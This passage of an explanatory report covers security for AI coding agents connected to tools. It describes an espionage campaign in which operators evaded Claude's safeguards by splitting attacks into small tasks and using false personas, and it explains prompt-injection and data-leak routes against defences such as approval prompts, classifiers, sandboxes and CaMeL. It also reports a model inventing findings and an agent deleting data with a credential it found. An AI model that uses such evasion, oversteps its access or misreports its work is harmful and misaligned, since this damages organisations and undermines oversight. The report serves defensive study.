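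These results are more reassuring than the benchmarks, in which researchers design attacks to succeed. But they measure only how often attacks were attempted and how often agents obeyed them, and there is no comparable count of thefts. Supabase's statement that no customer had reported a leak suggests that thefts were rare in 2025, but the evidence is not strong because a theft of this kind can look like ordinary work in the logs.

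### A coding agent used for espionage

In the cases so far, the attacker deceives somebody else's agent, but attackers can also run their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The GTG-1002 group built a framework around Claude Code and MCP tools and aimed it at about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, the agents surveyed targets, found and exploited weaknesses, moved between machines, collected credentials, and analysed and extracted data. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports several confirmed breaches. AI carried out 80–90%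 of the work, while people chose the targets and oversaw the main decisions to escalate.

The operators got past the model's safeguards by dividing the attacks into small tasks and adopting false personas. Many security tasks look the same whether a defender or an attacker requests them. A request to check one server for a known weakness resembles a coding agent's everyday bounded work, and the model may have no information about the larger campaign.

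There are good reasons to doubt the 80–90% figure, starting with the fact that it is unclear what a percentage of an attack measures. If it counts actions, an agent that scans thousands of addresses will account for nearly all of them, even when a person made the few important choices. People also designed the framework and decided how to split up the work. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have credentials that did not work, so someone had to check the results.

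The evidence also comes largely from one company, Anthropic. Trade press accounts, such as Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), repeat its findings without independently confirming them. Anthropic had mixed interests in publishing its report, which revealed a serious misuse of its product but also advertised how much the product could do.

Even if the figure were much lower, the result would be striking, because the group used a product sold for writing software to work inside other organisations' systems. The tools gave the agents a large action space, and the framework let them work for long stretches without direction. The agents fit the definition of a general-purpose operator less well on goal complexity, because people had already broken the campaign into manageable parts.

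MCP's contribution is uncertain because the agents could have run many of the same security programs from a terminal. The campaign is therefore better evidence of what a coding agent can do for a determined user than of what MCP added.

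## What keeps a connected agent within its task?

A model's resistance to planted instructions is too uneven to rely on alone, and it would not have helped at PocketOS, where nobody attacked the agent. Other limits work from outside the model. The weakest are labels that servers attach to their own tools, and the strictest are designs in which the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text.

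### Labels on tools

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to describe its tools' behaviour with annotations. Four of these matter for safety, and each is either true or false:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing | How a host might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt if the answer is yes |
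| destructiveHint | Can the tool's changes destroy something? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check the output for planted instructions |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, but the Model Context Protocol blog reported in March 2026 that many servers had no annotations and that hosts varied in how strictly they applied the defaults. The third label has become more important since July 2026, because clients must now resend a call if the reply is lost.

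Annotations are a weak safeguard because the server writes them. A server can label a tool as read-only and then delete files with it. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Under the specification, every annotation is a hint, and hosts should distrust hints from untrusted servers. But most hosts trust any server the user has installed, so they would continue to trust one that turned malicious after installation.

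Even an accurate label can be too coarse. The execute_sql tool in the payments example can look up one customer or delete a whole table, so its developer has to label it as destructive. A host that follows the label will warn users about every harmless lookup, and they will soon learn to ignore the warnings.

The maintainers distinguish a hint, which helps a host decide what to do, from a contract, which something enforces. If safety depends on a hint being true, they want the authorization system, the network or the tool's runtime environment to provide the guarantee. Hints are still useful for deciding when to ask the user a question.

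### Applications that never ask

With an approval prompt, the host runs a tool call only if the user agrees. MCP leaves this step to each host.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub for three kinds of control.

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| A log of at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
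| A list or switch that determines which servers or tools are active | 77.2% |
| An approval step that blocks a call until the user answers | 37.2% |

About a third (32.3%) had all three, while 20.0% had neither an approval step nor a way to restrict the active tools. In that group, the model can run any connected tool just by requesting it. Most of these applications keep a log, which may help users trace the cause of any damage afterwards.

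A language model did most of the classification, but its labels matched the researchers' 96.5% of the time in a final check of 30 projects. A larger limitation is that the study counts projects, not users. About a fifth of the projects are tools for building or testing AI systems, where a prompt before every call would serve little purpose. The sample also leaves out closed products such as Claude Desktop, which asked for confirmation by default in the GitHub demonstration. The 37.2% therefore reflects what developers choose when the protocol leaves the choice to them, not how many people use an agent without approvals.

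### Approving 97% of prompts

An approval step helps only if people read the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier company article. Most requests are probably safe, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. However, Anthropic also ran an experiment in which approving was clearly wrong.

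The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

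Many users have also reduced how often the agent asks for permission. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

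Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan can be wrong in more ways than a single command, and some users may reject a plan only to ask for changes. Still, the gap suggests that users think more carefully when they review the whole job at once than when they approve it piece by piece.

### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic responded by having software review most actions instead. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing within the project need no review, but a classifier (a second model) checks nearly every other action, including terminal commands and calls to connectors, and decides whether to block it.

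The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway its decisions, and text planted in a ticket can't reach it directly. A separate filter scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds planted instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

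This design has a drawback when a job spans several systems. In the payments example, the classifier would receive the database query for customer 5571 but not the log entry that contained the number, so it could not distinguish a number the agent had found from one it had invented.

In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed 6 that they stopped. It does less well on real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. In a set of 52 such actions from Anthropic's staff, an earlier version let through 17%, or about nine. That version also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, is not consent to overwrite the project's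 history.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Claude models with no permission checks was only 0.09%, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about 70%.

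All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the comparison with human review depends on how poor that review is. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode is clearly better than no checks and probably better than users approving actions out of habit, but its classifier misses some dangerous actions, so it is not a firm limit on what an agent can do.

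### Limits the agent cannot argue with

A firm limit blocks an action even if the model attempts it and the user approves it. Read-only mode is the simplest example. GitHub's server has one, and about 17% of users use it, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. In the payments job, read-only connectors would let the agent complete the first four steps and identify the missing currency, but a developer would have to open the pull request and update the ticket. As with Supabase's read-only mode, the agent could still pass what it reads to another connector that can write.

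An allow list restricts the agent to particular tools. It works well for narrow tools such as get_ticket but badly for general ones such as execute_sql or a terminal, because allowing one of these allows everything it can do. A list of approved servers is weaker still, because a server's tools can change after approval. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also warns about this problem.

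A service can enforce limits through the credentials it accepts. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends tokens that expire quickly, carry narrow permissions and work only with the intended service. Such a token would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because it would have expired before the agent found it and, even if still valid, would have covered only domain names. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a newer standard called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions than ordinary scopes, but someone still has to decide which permissions the job needs.

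A gateway is a program between a company's agents and the servers they use. It can refuse a call based on the tool, user or arguments, and it applies the same rules to every agent that goes through it. The NSA guide says that security proxies able to interpret MCP messages are still limited and immature, so organisations should use them with caution. It also recommends an older control, a proxy that allows outgoing connections only to listed addresses. This works even if the request comes from a terminal command, provided the network has no other way out.

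A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. If an agent tries to read a key outside the permitted files, the system blocks it. A sandbox that blocked access to the token would have prevented PocketOS's agent from using it.

Sandboxes have two weaknesses that matter especially for connected agents. First, they need constant adjustment, because each new capability requires configuration and each permitted address is a possible route for data to leave. An agent allowed to download code from GitHub may also be able to publish data there. Second, a sandbox on a laptop cannot control what a remote server does. If it allows a call to Supabase, the database can still carry out a deletion, so the agent's credential needs its own limit.

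### One rule in the payments job

Firm limits can also depend on what has already happened in a session. The maintainers give the example of a rule that blocks tools that can reach the outside world once a session has accessed private data. The rule is meant to counter the lethal trifecta by denying the agent a way to send that data out.

To apply the rule, the host records whether the session has read customer data. It updates this record after each result and checks it before each call, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model interpreting or following the rule.

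| Step | Tool | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | get_ticket, search_code, query_logs | The calls go through |
| 4 | execute_sql | The call goes through, and the host records that the session has read customer data |
| 5 | open_page, submit_form | The host blocks the browser because it can send data to any website |
| 6 | create_pull_request | The call goes through if the repository is private |
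| 7 | add_comment | The call goes through if only staff can read the ticket |

The rule therefore stops the job at step 5. The agent has found the cause and can edit the code, but it can't test the repair in the browser. An administrator could solve this by restricting the browser to the test shop's address. The rule should also block the comment in step 7 if the customer can read comments on the ticket, because a customer who planted instructions in the complaint could collect stolen data there.

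The rule also has to cover the coding agent's own tools. Between steps 4 and 5, the agent may use a terminal, which can send data with a single curl command. A host that checks only MCP calls would block the browser but not the terminal, so the terminal needs a sandbox without outside network access.

A less disruptive solution would be to keep customer data out of the session. The shop could offer a tool that reports only whether a customer's currency field is empty, so the host would have no reason to block the browser afterwards. But the shop's developers would have thought to build that tool only after learning that an empty currency field could be the problem.

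### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed a general rule for deciding when an agent may work unsupervised. Under its "Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a job needs all three properties, the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Because the third property includes making changes as well as communicating, the rule covers both sabotage and the data theft described by the lethal trifecta.

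The payments job has all three properties, since the agent reads a customer's complaint, queries the customer database and writes to the repository. Removing one would mean leaving out the complaint, the customer records or the repair. Many ordinary jobs have the same problem, because untrusted input is common.

The rule is easy to apply at the planning stage, but it relies on human supervision for the most useful jobs, and a person who approves 97% of prompts provides little oversight. It also addresses prompt injection rather than the agent's own mistakes, so an agent that reads only trusted files could satisfy the rule and still delete the wrong database.

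### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is meant to let an agent use untrusted data without following instructions contained in it. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program that specifies the tool calls, but it never receives their results. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text and has no tools.

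In simplified form, the start of a plan for the payments job might look like this:

```python
ticket = get_ticket("PAY-318")
order = quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
errors = query_logs(order)
customer = quarantined_model("Find the customer number", errors)
record = get_customer(customer)
```

If the complaint contains an instruction to email every customer record to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can return a wrong order number, but it can't add an email step to the program.

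Fixing the plan does not protect the data that passes through it. If the plan includes an email, planted text might still change the recipient or the contents. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks these labels against a policy. For example, if only the shop's staff may read a value from the customer database, the code would refuse to email it to anyone else.

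Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured what this costs by running CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. They compared it with Randori, an agent of their own that also tracks the source of data. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |
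| Randori, with checks always on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

The policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half. In the attack runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them. On this test, most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance, and the checks removed a small remaining risk. The checks could be more useful against an attacker who knew the plan and tried only to corrupt its data. With just 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points, so the table is not enough to conclude that Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL without checks.

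Randori avoids much of the loss by letting the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data before the model has seen any of that data. Without this option, MiMo-v2.5 completed 54.2% of the tasks instead of 64.6%. The option also explains the only two successful attacks in 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking shows that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but the user had asked the agent to use it.

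Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. A program can set a variable called `rich` to true, change it to false if an account balance is low, and send an email only if `rich` is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never records that `rich` depends on the balance. The email then reveals that the customer is rich. Randori runs on software with a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

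Another gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to summarise job applicants' details and send them to a colleague on Slack. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the result as untrusted data, but included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

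Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) tested several defences and found CaMeL much slower than lighter ones because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

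More basically, the planning model has to foresee what the job will require. Under CaMeL, results can determine which branch of the program runs, but they can't add a new branch. For the payments job, the plan would need a branch for every likely cause, which would make it much like the conventional script that a connected agent was supposed to improve on. CaMeL suits a job like sending a monthly report much better than an open-ended repair.

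### Official advice

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), according to CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises the advice as deploying agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks, and strictly controlling their privileges, with continuous monitoring and human oversight. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised individuals not to give agents broad access and to have a person review and approve their actions.

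The NSA's guide to MCP, also from May, is more technical. It recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a session with a public weather tool doesn't automatically get access to health records. It also advises running each tool in a sandbox and logging every call with its arguments and the identities involved. This grouping would directly limit dangerous combinations of tools, though the payments job would still need tools from several groups.

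NIST's work focuses on identity. In February, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and a later blog post draws on public comments on the paper. In the post, NIST advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. NIST also warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, even when its own permissions are narrow.

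The Australian agency wants a person to review and approve an agent's actions, while NIST warns that too many requests lead people to click "allow" without thinking. Anthropic's experiment supports NIST's concern. Both concerns can be met if people approve a few consequential decisions and firm limits apply to the rest. NIST mentions one version of this, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the job. But a plan approved at the start, like CaMeL's, can't include steps that nobody has thought of yet.

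### What the limits take away

Connectors are valuable because they let an agent combine systems in ways that nobody planned. Firm limits rule out some of those combinations, and they can't always separate the harmful ones from the useful ones. With the payment file in Garby's test, for example, a rule against acting on untrusted files blocks both the attacker's payment and the genuine one the user asked for.

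How much an agent loses from restrictions depends on its job. An agent that only reformats reports loses almost nothing without network access, while one that investigates faults may need the access that makes it dangerous. Setting limits for each kind of job therefore makes sense, though it takes more work than a single company-wide policy.

People are also tempted to remove limits that get in their way. Anthropic says teams at the payroll company Gusto had been moving towards bypassing permission checks because they were tired of the prompts. A moderately strict limit that people leave on can protect them better than a very strict one they switch off. This is the best argument for automatic review, despite its misses.

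Administrators can prevent staff from switching off an agent's limits, but only if they know about the agent. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that security teams see only about a third of their organisation's use of AI. The vendor has an interest in a low figure, but an employee can install an agent on a laptop and give it a personal login, and it will then run outside the company's gateway and sandbox.
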